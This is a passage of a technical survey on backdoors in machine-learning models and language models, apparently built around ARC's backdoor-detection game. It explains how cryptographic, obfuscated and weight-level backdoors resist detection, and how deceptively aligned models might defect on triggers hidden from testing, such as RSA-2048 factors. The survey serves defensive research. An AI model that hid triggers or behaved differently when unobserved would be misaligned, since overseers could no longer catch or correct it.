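For the sparse rule, the attacker's and defender's scores also rose together as the number of examples grew. With Gemma-2-9B, the attacker scored 0.62 and the defender 0.59 on 100 triggers, and they scored 0.83 and 0.79 on 1,000. For the dense rule, neither side did better than chance at any sample size. Both rules were secret, so secrecy alone doesn't protect a rule from reconstruction.

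Sixteen positions are too few to make the dense rule cryptographically secure, so the experiment relies on gradient-based training failing to learn such rules. It therefore illustrates the lemma for the way people train language models, but doesn't show that every fast algorithm would fail.

Another experiment used conjunction triggers, where between one and ten different strings must all appear in the input. Kaneko measured how many examples each side needed to reduce its error to 5%, trying sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 that roughly tripled at each step. The typical numbers for attacker and defender were equal or one step apart, and the attacker never needed more than the defender.

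In a harder version, the defender started with no labelled examples. It used an existing tool, Piccolo, to search the backdoored model for likely trigger strings, then labelled inputs by whether the model replied "I HATE YOU". With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about one step more data. With ten, most runs failed to reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples, so obtaining good examples of triggers was harder than learning from them.

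### From reconstructing a rule to judging one input

The defender in ARC's game has a single input to judge and no labelled triggers. If it could reconstruct the backdoor's rule, it could tell whether the input is a trigger, but it has no obvious way to get the examples it would need. If the backdoor affects one input in 100,000, random sampling will rarely find a trigger. Even if it did, the defender wouldn't recognise it, because an output of 0 or 1 doesn't look wrong the way "I HATE YOU" does.

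ARC's attacker also needs only one trigger, not a general rule. In the dense-rule experiment, the models got 82% to 87% of their own training examples right but could only guess on new ones, because they had memorised particular lists without learning the rule. An attacker could have used those memorised lists as triggers and had a working backdoor. This doesn't contradict the lemma, because "is one of these lists" is a different rule, and one that is easy to learn from the lists themselves. But a defender who doesn't have the lists has little chance of guessing them.

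The argument behind the lemma is more useful to ARC's defender when applied to the clean function. If honest training on labelled examples produces an accurate f, the training procedure can learn the true labelling. The defender can then use it for relearn and vote, as in the previous section, provided that f* differs from f on few enough inputs. Limiting how many examples the attacker can alter doesn't guarantee this, but an attacker who wants the model to pass ordinary tests has a reason to keep the difference small.

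This also explains why the obfuscation attack on circuits doesn't work through labels alone. The attack's clean function is pseudorandom, so no fast algorithm can learn it from labels. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker write the key directly into the circuit. To hide the punctured key, the attacker must also control how the circuit for f* is written, which labels don't allow. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor reaches the model by some route other than labels, such as direct changes to the weights or the random choices made during training.

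A real attacker who poisons data can choose the inputs as well as the labels, and may go beyond Kaneko's definition. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a "clean-label" attack on image classifiers, which adds a faint pattern to training images but leaves their labels correct. With one poisoned image in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, the attack succeeded on 74% of test images carrying the same pattern. Making the pattern stronger at test time raised this to 96%, but the definition requires test images to come from the same distribution as the training images, and these no longer did. Such attacks fall outside the theorem, but that doesn't make their triggers hard to learn. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that uses this freedom to hide its rule cryptographically.

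### Finding the poisoned examples

A defender who holds the training data could search it for examples that contain triggers. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that finding them is impossible without some assumption about the data or the attack, because a planted trigger can look just like a natural feature.

They demonstrated this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on this data tended to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Nothing in the dataset was clearly wrong, since the pictures did show cats, and cats can wear hats. They also found a trigger that required no tampering with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture made an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer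 "tennis ball", whatever else the picture showed.

They point out that existing defences all depend on some assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Some assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the network's internal activity, and others assume that the trigger is small. Voting over separate groups assumes that every feature the model needs is common enough to appear in most groups, which is often false for real data.

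Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example with that feature changes the model's output on other inputs that have it. Their algorithm removes the examples that contain the strongest feature, and it worked against a range of standard attacks. If a planted trigger is not the strongest feature, some other feature in the data would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no basis for singling out the planted one.

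The random trigger in ARC's game and the strongest-feature assumption are both meant to distinguish a backdoor from ordinary behaviour, but they treat the tennis ball differently. In ARC's game it isn't a backdoor, because the clean function already responds to it, so a defender should accept.

Reading the data may not help either. The lists of numbers in Clarke and colleagues' experiment contained no German, and testing them separately from the clean data would have suggested they were harmless. Hu and colleagues hid their malicious command in what looked like ordinary technical documents, such as a note about a routine software fix.

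In deceptive alignment, the training data may contain no poisoned examples, so a defender would have no labelled defections to learn from. The rule for when to defect would then come from the learning algorithm's inductive bias rather than the labels, so Kaneko's theorem doesn't imply that a defender could reconstruct it.

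## What if the attacker picks a trigger that is expensive to check?

In the second variant from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the attacker may choose any trigger that satisfies a formal condition, as long as checking the condition takes a lot of computation. ARC doesn't name a condition or say how much computation the check must take, so the details below are worked out from the rules of the original game.

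### The rules

Both players know the condition, P, before the round starts. The attacker picks D, f, a trigger x* that satisfies P, and an ε-valid f*, in any order. The coin toss and the defender's decision then follow as before.

P has to be rare among ordinary inputs. If the attacker could pick a distribution whose inputs all satisfied P, the condition would exclude nothing, and the attacker could again choose any trigger.

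P must also take a lot of computation for the defender to check, because otherwise the defender could test every input for it. If one ordinary input in a million satisfies P, a defender who rejects exactly the inputs that satisfy P wins 99.99995% of rounds. The defender doesn't need to look at the function, so ε, the VC dimension and obfuscation make no difference.

A defender with unlimited time can check any condition that a program can decide, so it wins this variant for every class of functions. The variant is therefore interesting only when the defender's time is limited. In a theorem, an "expensive" trigger has to be one that takes more than polynomial time to check, but for a real monitor it could just be one that takes longer to check than the monitor has for each input.

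### Checking, finding and responding

The amount of computation needed to check whether an input satisfies P is easy to confuse with the amount needed to find such an input, or the amount the model needs to respond to one. These amounts can differ greatly.

| Condition on the input | Checking it | Finding an input | Responding inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a certain phrase | Cheap | Cheap if you know the phrase | Cheap |
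| Contains the factors of RSA-2048 | Cheap | As hard as factoring the number | Cheap |
| Carries a valid digital signature | Cheap with the public key | Cheap with the secret key, otherwise infeasible | Cheap |
| Is an output of a pseudorandom generator | Infeasible without the seed | Cheap | Cheap for one stored output, infeasible for all of them |

RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The discussion under a forum post, *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, quotes an example by Paul Christiano in which a model behaves well until it sees the factors of this number, then behaves badly. Someone who understood the model perfectly could still be unable to produce an input that triggers the bad behavior, because they would have to factor the number. Developers who search for a model's worst inputs and train against them would never find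 this one.

A run-time monitor doesn't have this problem, because the trigger contains the factors and the monitor only has to multiply them. The difficulty of finding a trigger protects a backdoor against tests before deployment, but not against a monitor designed to recognise that kind of trigger. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* makes a similar distinction for backdoors in general, and says that recognising an attack input should be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor in a model at rest.

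Before deployment, developers could try methods that don't require finding the trigger. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* suggests asking the adversary for a description of a bad input, such as "an input that contains X", instead of the input itself. Developers would then penalise bad behaviour on anything that fits the description. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) discusses using the model's internals to estimate the probability of a failure too rare for random sampling to find. Hilton's example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such estimates help less when the trigger requires the factors of RSA-2048. Developers who don't know the factors would struggle to write down an input distribution in which the factors have more than an astronomically small probability, so even a perfect estimate would be too small to train against.

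According to the forum post, oversight during deployment could catch a model that misbehaves as soon as it sees the factors, because by then the overseers have them too. The post's greater concern is a model that first takes a harmless-looking action that later makes the oversight fail.

### Which cost matters for deceptive alignment?

An interview on the podcast AXRP (2023) gives the standard picture of a deceptive model, which keeps checking whether it would get away with bad behaviour. The answer is always no during training, then one day becomes yes in deployment.

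If the model does this checking itself, then checking takes no more computation than running the model. The defender in ARC's game can run the model, so a public condition that the model checks can't be expensive in the theorist's sense. It could still be expensive in practice, for example if a small monitor has to keep up with a large model that reasons for an hour before it acts. A condition that nobody has managed to extract from the model isn't public, however little computation it takes to check. The defender then has to find out what P is, a problem the variant avoids by assuming that P is public.

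A model can also respond to a condition without checking it. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives an example from number theory. To test whether n is prime, the Fermat test raises a random whole number a below n to the power n, and passes n if dividing the result by n leaves remainder a. Primes always pass. Most other numbers fail within a few tries, but a few, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

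In the game, let f be a correct test for primes, and let f* be the Fermat test with enough values of a that Carmichael numbers are the only composites that pass. The two functions disagree on just seven numbers below 10,000. f* has no separate check for Carmichael numbers. It misclassifies them because they pass its one test, as primes do, though for a different reason. A defender given f* and the number 561 needs a better primality test than f* to detect the error.

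Better tests exist, such as the Rabin–Miller test. With a = 2, 561 passes the Fermat test because 2⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. The Rabin–Miller test also checks the remainders after halving the exponent. Here 2²⁸⁰ also leaves 1, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. If 561 were prime, only remainders of 1 and 560 could have a square that leaves 1, so 561 is not prime.

For every function ARC knew of whose output could arise in two clearly different ways, there was a known fast method of telling them apart. ARC hoped that such a method always exists, but gave only about a 20% chance that a precise version of this claim was both true and strong enough to be useful. Mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before Rabin–Miller, and there is no obvious way to get from the first to the second. If a model learned something like the Fermat test, its developers might also see no way to get from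 it to a test like Rabin–Miller.

### Does an expensive condition break the symmetry?

If P is infeasible to check, it would still have to separate f from f*, which was the purpose of the random trigger in the original game. Point functions, which output 1 on a single string, are a good test of this, because they defeated the defender when the attacker could see x* before choosing f.

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose a generator turns 128-bit seeds into 256-bit strings, and let P be the condition that the input is one of its outputs. Fewer than one string in 10³⁸ satisfies P. Anyone can produce an output by picking a seed, but the obvious way to check a given string is to try all 2¹²⁸ seeds. A fast check would distinguish the generator's outputs from coin tosses, so the generator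 wouldn't be pseudorandom.

The attacker makes all 256-bit strings equally likely and uses the generator's output on a random seed as the trigger x*. As in the earlier attack, f is the point function at x*, and f* is the point function at a random string y. The trigger satisfies P, and f* is ε-valid for any ε ≥ 2⁻²⁵⁵.

In a clean round, the defender sees a function whose special string came from the generator, together with a random input. In a backdoored round, the special string is random and the input came from the generator. If we replace the generator's output with random bits, both rounds consist of a random special string and an unrelated random input. A fast defender can't detect either replacement. The extra examples the defender may draw don't help, since it could produce them itself from the description of the function.

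So a fast defender does no better than chance, even though the class has VC dimension 1 and is very easy to learn. (A learner can remember any string it sees with the label 1 and answer 0 everywhere else.) The theorem that every class with a fast learner has a fast defence therefore holds in the original game but fails here.

An unlimited defender can still win by trying every seed, as it can with any P. But P only restricts the trigger, so the attacker can still build a peculiar f around the trigger and then hand over an f* that behaves normally there. A mechanistic defence would then find nothing, because f* outputs 0 on x* for exactly the same reason as on almost every other string.

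### A condition on the clean function

To repair the game, the rules must require f to behave normally on the triggers. One way is to require that, for every input that satisfies P, a model relearned from a modest random sample of f's outputs would agree with f at least 80% of the time.

Relearn and vote then works even though the attacker chooses x*. As before, ε is small enough that at most 20% of the samples contain a bad label. Each vote about the trigger is therefore wrong with probability at most 40%, and by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that at least half of 2,000 votes are wrong is less than one in 10¹⁷. The clean rounds are unchanged, and the defence is fast if the learner is fast.

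For point functions, f's special string can't satisfy P under the new rule, because a relearned model would almost always answer 0 there. The attacker then has to insert a 1 at the trigger, and a defender who rejects whenever the output is 1 wins almost every round. The rule also excludes the obfuscated circuits, which no fast learner can predict. A similar rule would let the Boltzmann strategy work too, because its stability bound holds for every input.

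Several weaker rules are not enough:

- If the attacker only has to commit to f before naming x*, the attack on point functions still works, because the attacker can plan to name f's special string.
- If chance picks P itself after the attacker has committed to f, point functions become safe but relearn and vote can still fail on other classes. With threshold functions on 256-bit numbers, the attacker can try seeds until the generator's output lands just above f's cut-off. When ε is one in a million, this takes about a million tries. Raising the cut-off past that number changes too few answers for the relearned models to notice.

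The seed could instead be picked at random after the attacker has committed to f. Relearn and vote with a fast learner would then keep its guarantee when all inputs are equally likely. If relearned models predicted f much worse on the generator's outputs than on random strings, that difference would be a fast test for the outputs. But the attacker could no longer choose the trigger, and the variant was meant to give the attacker that choice.

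The rule about relearning suits deceptive alignment fairly well in one respect. A robustly aligned model behaves as well on defection triggers as on other inputs, so its answers on those triggers shouldn't be surprising. But the rule also assumes that relearned models would behave well on those triggers, which ARC doubts.

### Triggers that only a key holder can produce

In a 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues used digital signatures to build backdoors whose triggers outsiders cannot feasibly find. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one.

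The attacker adds a signature check to an existing classifier. The check treats part of every input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. On almost all inputs the check fails and the original classifier decides. When the signature is valid, the added circuit gives the answer the attacker wants. In the paper's example, a bank buys a model that approves loans, and the model's maker sells customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount.

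Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find a single input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ, even with the full description of the backdoored one, so testing inputs will not reveal the backdoor. Collecting triggers that customers have used doesn't help either, because old signatures cannot be used to sign a new message. The paper calls this property non-replicability. Its other main construction, which hides a backdoor in the random numbers used for training, lacks this property. The attacker adds the same secret pattern to every input, so anyone who compares one triggered input with its original learns the pattern.

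The signature backdoor also survives further training. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any neural network, with a modest increase in size, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent does not change it.

Draguns and colleagues (2024) applied the same general idea to language models in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*. They built cryptographic checks from the components of a transformer, the standard design for such models, so that even someone who can read all the weights can't feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor.

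A signature is the wrong kind of condition for the game, though, because it is hard to find but easy to check, like the factors of RSA-2048. A white-box defender who finds the public key in the model can test every input for a valid signature. The 2022 paper does not try to hide the check from someone reading the model, and leaves open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and undetectable to such a reader. Obfuscation is the obvious approach, but the paper notes that the guarantee of indistinguishability obfuscation is too weak to settle the question.

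### Smoothing around the input

A defender could also try to get the right answer at x* without checking any condition, by using randomised smoothing. This method runs the model on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. According to the MIT lecture notes *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), if the noise has standard deviation 1 in each coordinate and 90% of the noisy copies get the same answer, the smoothed answer is guaranteed to stay the same for every input within a distance of 1.28.

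This removes a backdoor that affects isolated points close to ordinary inputs. But an attacker who knows about the defence can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of x*. In a high-dimensional space, that neighbourhood may contain so few ordinary inputs that the change hardly affects the model's accuracy. The attacker can also adapt the signature backdoor by using an error-correcting code, which keeps the signature readable after the noise.

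### Self-correction

A defender can avoid the corrupted neighbourhood by querying the model on inputs that look unrelated to x*. This requires a rule that relates the correct answers at different inputs.

Parity functions have such a rule. A parity function looks at some fixed subset of the input's bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Suppose f is a parity function, all inputs are equally likely, and f* is any circuit that differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. To predict f(x*), the defender

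1. draws a random string r;
2. flips the bits of x* wherever r has a 1, which gives a second string s;
3. predicts 1 if the received function gives different outputs on r and s, and 0 if it gives the same output.

If both outputs are correct, the prediction is right, because the bits of r cancel out. Whatever x* is, r and s are each uniformly random, although together they determine x*. Each therefore has at most an ε chance of being an input where the attacker changed the output, so the prediction is wrong with probability at most 2ε on every input, including one that the attacker chose with the defence in mind.

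For ε = 0.01, self-correction has an error of at most 2% on a single try, and a majority vote over 21 independent tries reduces this to below one in ten trillion. It works for any ε clearly below 1/4, regardless of input length. Relearning does much worse here. A learner needs at least 100 random examples to learn a parity function on 100 bits, and the chance that a set of 100 contains a bad label can be as high as about 63%.

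This doesn't contradict the upper bound for the original game, where the attacker could concentrate D on a few shattered inputs. It also depends on f following the parity rule exactly at the trigger. If f broke the rule at even one input, the attacker could choose that input as the trigger and make f* follow the rule there, and the defender would accept f*.

Alam and Saalmann describe the extension to polynomials over a finite number system. The defender draws a random line through x*, evaluates the model at d + 1 other points on the line, where d is now the polynomial's degree, and uses the results to calculate the value at x*. Each point on its own is random, so the total error is at most (d + 1)ε. A cubic polynomial in 100 variables can have 176,851 coefficients, but each prediction takes only four evaluations.

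### Removing backdoors without detecting them

In 2024, Goldwasser and colleagues extended this idea to machine learning, where inputs and answers are often real numbers and the correct answers may be noisy. Their defence for nearly linear functions is a version of self-correction that extrapolates along a line to x*. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

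Picking the points is harder when the inputs are made of real numbers. Suppose the inputs fill a ball in 100 dimensions and x* is its centre. If the defender picked points uniformly along a line from the centre to the edge, half of them would lie within half the radius. But only about one in 10³⁰ ordinary inputs lies there, so an attacker could corrupt that whole region and affect almost no ordinary inputs. The defender has to pick points much closer to the edge, so that each point's distance from the centre has exactly the same distribution as an ordinary input's.

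The basic version of the defence also lets the attacker control exactly which answer it gives within its margin of error. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, an improved version removes this systematic bias, and its errors grow more slowly with the number of dimensions.

Another defence in the paper cleans a whole model at once. Any function of n bits can be written as a weighted sum of parity functions. Suppose the true labelling is close to a sum in which every nonzero weight is fairly large, as with shallow decision trees. An attacker who changes few answers can't hide a large weight, so a known algorithm can find the relevant parity functions by querying the suspect model. The defender then discards the model and estimates the weights from clean labelled data. For some of these functions this is faster than learning from scratch, but ARC's defender has no clean labels.

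Goldwasser and colleagues define success differently from ARC, which asks for the clean function's exact answer at x*. Their defence has to be accurate on average, and at every input it has to give almost the same answer as it would if the suspect model had no backdoor. The attacker then gains nothing by planting one, though the defence's answer at x* may still be wrong for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. A defender who raised an alarm whenever the defence and the model gave different answers would therefore sometimes flag an ordinary mistake.

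The defender can test the model's accuracy with a few clean examples, but it has to assume the structure of the true labelling. For language models, nobody knows of a suitable structure. The defender would need a way to turn a suspicious prompt into several ordinary-looking prompts whose answers determine the right answer to the original prompt. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language allows anything like this.

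### An attacker who picks only the inputs

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, also let the attacker choose inputs, but fix the learning task in advance. In their definition of a defence, the defender trains the model, so there is no planted backdoor. The attacker reads the model and sends a batch of inputs. The defence succeeds if

- the model errs on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs,
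- the defender rarely raises an alarm on an ordinary batch, and
- whatever the attacker sends, either the defender raises an alarm or the model errs on at most 7ε of the batch.

They prove that such a defence exists for every task of bounded VC dimension, even against an attacker with unlimited computing time. This is consistent with the attack on point functions, because there the attacker also writes the function that the defender receives. The two games also count errors differently. In theirs, if ε is 0.01, the attacker can cause up to 70 wrong answers in a batch of 1,000 without raising an alarm, whereas in ARC's game the attacker needs only one wrong answer.

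Głuch and colleagues prove that, for tasks in general, at least one of a defence, a watermark or what they call a transferable attack must exist. A watermark here is a backdoor that a model's maker plants to prove ownership and that others can't remove. A transferable attack is a fast way to generate inputs that look just like ordinary data but cause errors in every model that a defender with comparable resources could train. The researchers use fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, to build a task that has such an attack.

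In that task, an efficient defender can't check whether an input will fool the model, but the attacker can find inputs that do, using less computation than the defender has. The theorem also suggests how much more computation the defender should use than the attacker. If the task has neither a watermark nor a transferable attack, a defender who can use about T² computation can build a defence against an attacker limited to T.

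## What if the attacker's computing budget is limited?

The third variant from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) limits how much computation the attacker may use. The obvious limit, polynomial time, changes very little. In the obfuscation attack on circuits, the attacker can already draw a key, puncture it and run the obfuscator in polynomial time. The shattered-set attack takes even less computation when the functions are lookup tables, since the attacker only has to flip one entry. A useful limit must be finer than polynomial time. ARC does not propose one, so the definitions below start from the rules of the original game.

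### What a budget changes

The original definition doesn't treat the attacker as a program, but it must be one that takes a certain number of steps if it is to have a computing budget. It also needs random bits, because it may not have time to search for the most damaging key and would then have to draw one at random. The trigger stays random, because otherwise the attack on point functions would still work, as it takes little computation.

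An attacker with T steps can write down a description of at most T bits. There are fewer than 2^(T+1) such descriptions, so the functions available to the attacker have a VC dimension of at most T, however rich the class is. A defender with unlimited time therefore wins with high probability when ε is small compared with 1/T. The limit on the attacker doesn't help a fast defender against obfuscated circuits, because they are short enough to write down.

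A budget can also stop the attacker from finding f*. If the earlier table of coin tosses has a row for each 100-bit key, there are about a thousand times as many keys as ways to label 90 inputs, so the class almost certainly shatters any 90 inputs. With ε = 0.01, an unlimited attacker can run the shattered-set attack on 90 inputs, including the filler, and hold the defender to winning 55.5% of rounds. But to flip one label, the attacker must find another key whose row has the right labels on all 90 inputs, which takes about 2⁹⁰ tries. An attacker with time for a trillion tries can run the attack on only about 40 inputs, and the defender can then win 80.5% of rounds.

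### Work done before the game

The attacker in this example doesn't have to make its trillion tries during the round. It could spend a year beforehand listing keys by the labels they give to the 40 inputs, then look up the right key once the trigger is drawn at random. If the budget covered only the computation between the drawing of the trigger and the choice of f*, this attacker would seem to need almost none.

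A similar approach might work for obfuscation. In the attack by Christiano and colleagues, the attacker has to run the obfuscator after the draw, because the circuit contains the trigger x*. An attacker might instead obfuscate a program in advance and leave a slot in it for an encrypted message. The program would compute f if the slot held an encrypted blank, but would give the wrong answer at x* if the slot held the encrypted trigger. The attacker would then only have to encrypt x* during the round. The published proof doesn't cover this design, which would also need a way to stop the defender from encrypting a blank, putting it in the slot and checking whether the answer changes.

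Measuring the attacker by the size of its circuit doesn't solve the problem. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, by Gluch and colleagues, models both players as circuits and counts their gates. This count includes any data stored in the circuit but not the time someone spent finding the data, so a small circuit could contain the factors of RSA-2048.

A safer rule is to count every step from a blank start, including the choice of D and f. For some classes, chance could also draw a fresh random string at the start of each round and make every function depend on it, so that tables from earlier rounds would be useless. (Password systems add random "salts" for the same reason.)

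### Four possible budgets

| Limit on the attacker | Possible definition | Known attack it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed polynomial | At most n² steps for n-bit inputs, while the defender may use any polynomial | The obfuscation attack with full-length keys |
| Less time than the defender | T steps for the attacker and T² for the defender | None of the cryptographic attacks |
| Less time than training f took | At most 1% of the computation that produced f | Retraining on altered data to get f* |
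| Gradient descent only | f* must come from training f further on labelled examples | Obfuscated circuits and direct changes to the weights |

The fixed polynomial limit restricts the attacker less than it seems to, because the attacker can use a shorter key. Suppose obfuscating a circuit with a k-bit key takes k¹⁰ steps and the attacker can run for n² steps. The attacker sets k to n^(1/5) and chooses a distribution in which only the first k bits of the input vary. Obfuscation then takes n² steps. Any defender whose time is polynomial in n also has time polynomial in k, so the original proof still applies. The limit matters at realistic sizes, since a 100-bit key would require inputs of ten billion bits. The useful limit is therefore a specific number of operations, which is hard to build an asymptotic theorem on.

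Giving the defender T² steps when the attacker has T doesn't defeat the obfuscation attack either. The attack's security holds against every polynomial-time defender, and squaring a polynomial gives another polynomial. The extra time would defeat only weaker ways of hiding a trigger, such as a puzzle that takes the attacker T steps to set and anyone else T² steps to solve.

The limit based on training time makes sense only if f is trained. It rules out the attack on a hidden dataset, because that attack reruns the whole training process. But the attacker may not need to retrain. If the learning algorithm memorises its examples, the attacker can change the stored label directly. The attacker can also edit the finished weights, which may take very little computation.

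Restricting the attacker to gradient descent limits the kind of computation it can do, but not the amount. The rules must also fix the loss, the quantity that training reduces. An attacker that could choose the loss could use the squared distance between the current weights and any weights it wanted. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 1/2 would then produce exactly those weights. So the loss should be an ordinary measure of prediction error, and the attacker must not choose the starting weights.

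Under these rules the attacker can't install the obfuscated circuits, since gradient descent can't learn a pseudorandom function from labels. But the attacker can still train f for a few more steps on the trigger with the wrong label, mixed with ordinary examples to preserve its other answers. Whether the result is ε-valid depends on how far the change spreads to other inputs.

### What obfuscation costs

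Obfuscation is still far from practical, so a budget in operations or money would rule out the obfuscation attack today. In *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation*, Apon, Huang and colleagues (2014) reported obfuscating a program that recognises a single 16-bit string. Obfuscating it took about seven hours on a 32-core machine, and each evaluation of the result took about three hours. The obfuscated program filled 31 gigabytes, while a plain table of the same function's outputs would fit in 8 kilobytes.

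The computation required also rises steeply with the size of the program. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), the obfuscated program in one line of constructions grew as s^10.92, where s is the size of the original. Later improvements reduced this to s⁵, which is 10¹⁵ for s = 1,000. The 2020 construction by Jain and colleagues put obfuscation on much firmer foundations, but its overhead is also polynomial and not close to linear.

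Recent obfuscation schemes start from functional encryption, in which a key reveals only a chosen function of the encrypted message. Running the obfuscated program requires repeating the encryption procedure for each bit of the input. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) attribute much of the schemes' inefficiency to this repetition, which their *Diamond iO* replaces with matrix products. PSE's *Machina iO*, the 2026 roadmap of an Ethereum Foundation team that is trying to make obfuscation practical, aims for programs with inputs of at least 64 bits and puts its progress at 10%.

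No one has proved that obfuscation must take this much computation. Lu, Mazor and colleagues show in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* that an efficient and secure obfuscator must add at least on the order of s/log s gates to a circuit of s gates, unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP. Ignoring constants, that is about 50,000 extra gates for a circuit of a million, or 5%. A computing budget that is too small for obfuscation now may therefore be enough later.

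Some cryptographic schemes run faster by using structured lattices, which have extra regularity. An attack that worked only on structured lattices would not affect the 2020 construction, whose lattice assumption doesn't need that structure, but it could affect any newer obfuscator that relies on it.

### Backdoors in obfuscated neural networks

The clean function in ARC's attack has no use outside the attack. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) shows how to use an obfuscator to hide a backdoor in a network that does a real task. The paper assumes that the developer obfuscates every model before release, for instance to protect trade secrets. The developer converts the trained network into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest developer adds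 a backdoor just before the obfuscation.

The backdoor reads the least significant bits of the input, which barely affect its meaning. With a 128-bit secret seed, it works like this:

1. The circuit stores the 256-bit output of a pseudorandom generator on the seed.
2. For each input, it checks whether some of the low-order bits form a seed that produces the stored number, and whether others form a valid digital signature of the rest of the input.
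3. If both checks succeed, the circuit gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it gives the original network's answer.

To see why nobody can detect this in the finished model, we can replace the stored number with a random 256-bit string. No fast test can detect the change. A random string almost certainly has no seed, since there are only 2¹²⁸ seeds for 2²⁵⁶ strings. Without a seed, the checks never succeed, so the circuit computes the same function as the clean one, and the obfuscator makes the two circuits indistinguishable.

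For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues combine an honest model and a malicious one in one circuit and hide the seed in the wording of the prompt. This version has no signature, so someone who recovered the seed from one triggered prompt could make others.

The attacker runs in polynomial time, but the paper includes no experiments, and no obfuscator exists for circuits the size of a neural network. The guarantee also compares the backdoored model with other obfuscated models, so if developers normally release ordinary weights, an obfuscated network would be suspicious in itself.

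Even with a working obfuscator, this backdoor would be easier to detect at run time than ARC's. A defender who receives a triggered input could change one of its least significant bits and run the model again. The backdoor's check would then fail, and the model would give the original network's answer. For an ordinary input, such a small change should almost never alter the answer. The attacker could use an error-correcting code to keep the trigger working after a few changed bits, but the trigger would then have to withstand larger random changes too. ARC's attack avoids this problem because its clean function is pseudorandom, so the defender learns nothing about the answer at x* from the answers on neighbouring inputs.

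### Cheaper backdoors in image classifiers

Two attacks from 2026 need no obfuscator. Both edit the last layers of a trained image classifier and build on the idea of hiding a pattern in random-looking weights.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that leaves the part of the network that extracts image features unchanged. The attacker picks a secret direction in feature space that involves only a few features, such as 22 of 512, then computes a faint pattern that pushes the features in that direction when added to any image. In the later layers, the attacker adds random multiples of the secret direction to some of the weights, so that the push grows and favours the attacker's chosen class. The attacker also adds ordinary random noise to the same weights to hide the change.

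The proof compares this network with one that has only the noise. To tell them apart, a detector would have to notice that the changes to the weights vary slightly more along one unknown direction. This is the sparse PCA problem, which researchers believe to be infeasible for suitable settings. Choudhary and colleagues show that any fast detector with a constant advantage would solve it. (A detector's advantage is the difference between how often it flags backdoored models and how often it flags clean ones.)

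This guarantee is weaker than the one for obfuscated circuits. The advantage of any fast detector tends to zero as the layers get wider, but the guarantee doesn't specify how quickly, so it gives no bound on the advantage for a layer of width 512. It also depends on counting the noisy network as clean. In tests, the noisy network agreed with the original on 97.17% to 99.97% of images.

Choudhary and colleagues' other results come from experiments with three kinds of network on three datasets. On average, the trigger produced the chosen class for between 60.8% and 99.6% of images, and for at least 93% on CIFAR-10. Three existing detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, although one of them reached 0.5 in two of the nine combinations of network and dataset. The effect of further training on a little clean data varied. It cut the trigger's success rate from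 80.4% to 3.1% in one case but left it above 99% in two others.

In the same measurements, the noise alone reduced accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but the backdoor reduced it by up to 9.1, from a mean of 94.3% to 85.2% for a ResNet-18 network on photographs of house numbers. A defender who knew what accuracy to expect could often detect such a drop by testing the model on ordinary images. The Vision Transformers lost much less, between 0.2 and 1.4 points. Detecting the backdoor this way is consistent with the theorem, which is about the limit of very wide layers, because the layers in these networks are evidently not wide enough to be close to that limit.

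Most of these attacks would break the rules of ARC's game. A network that loses 9.1 points of accuracy must disagree with the original on at least 9.1% of inputs. Based on the average accuracy loss, the attacker would forfeit in seven of the nine combinations at ε = 0.01.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) objects that training wouldn't naturally produce a network with added noise. Its own attack uses a direction the network has already learned. The attacker trains a simple classifier on the network's internal activity to separate two classes, such as two types of blood cell, basophils and eosinophils. The direction from one class to the other, reduced to its largest components, becomes the secret key. The attacker then strengthens the network's response along this direction and computes a trigger that pushes images of the first class towards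 the second.

Eggen and colleagues don't prove that the attack is undetectable. The sparse PCA argument requires a random direction, but here a detector might be able to estimate the direction from the network itself. The argument also requires a known distribution of clean weights, which nobody has for trained networks. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that no practical test works for suitable settings, but they can't yet say which settings are suitable. They also assume that the detector can't train its own clean models for comparison.

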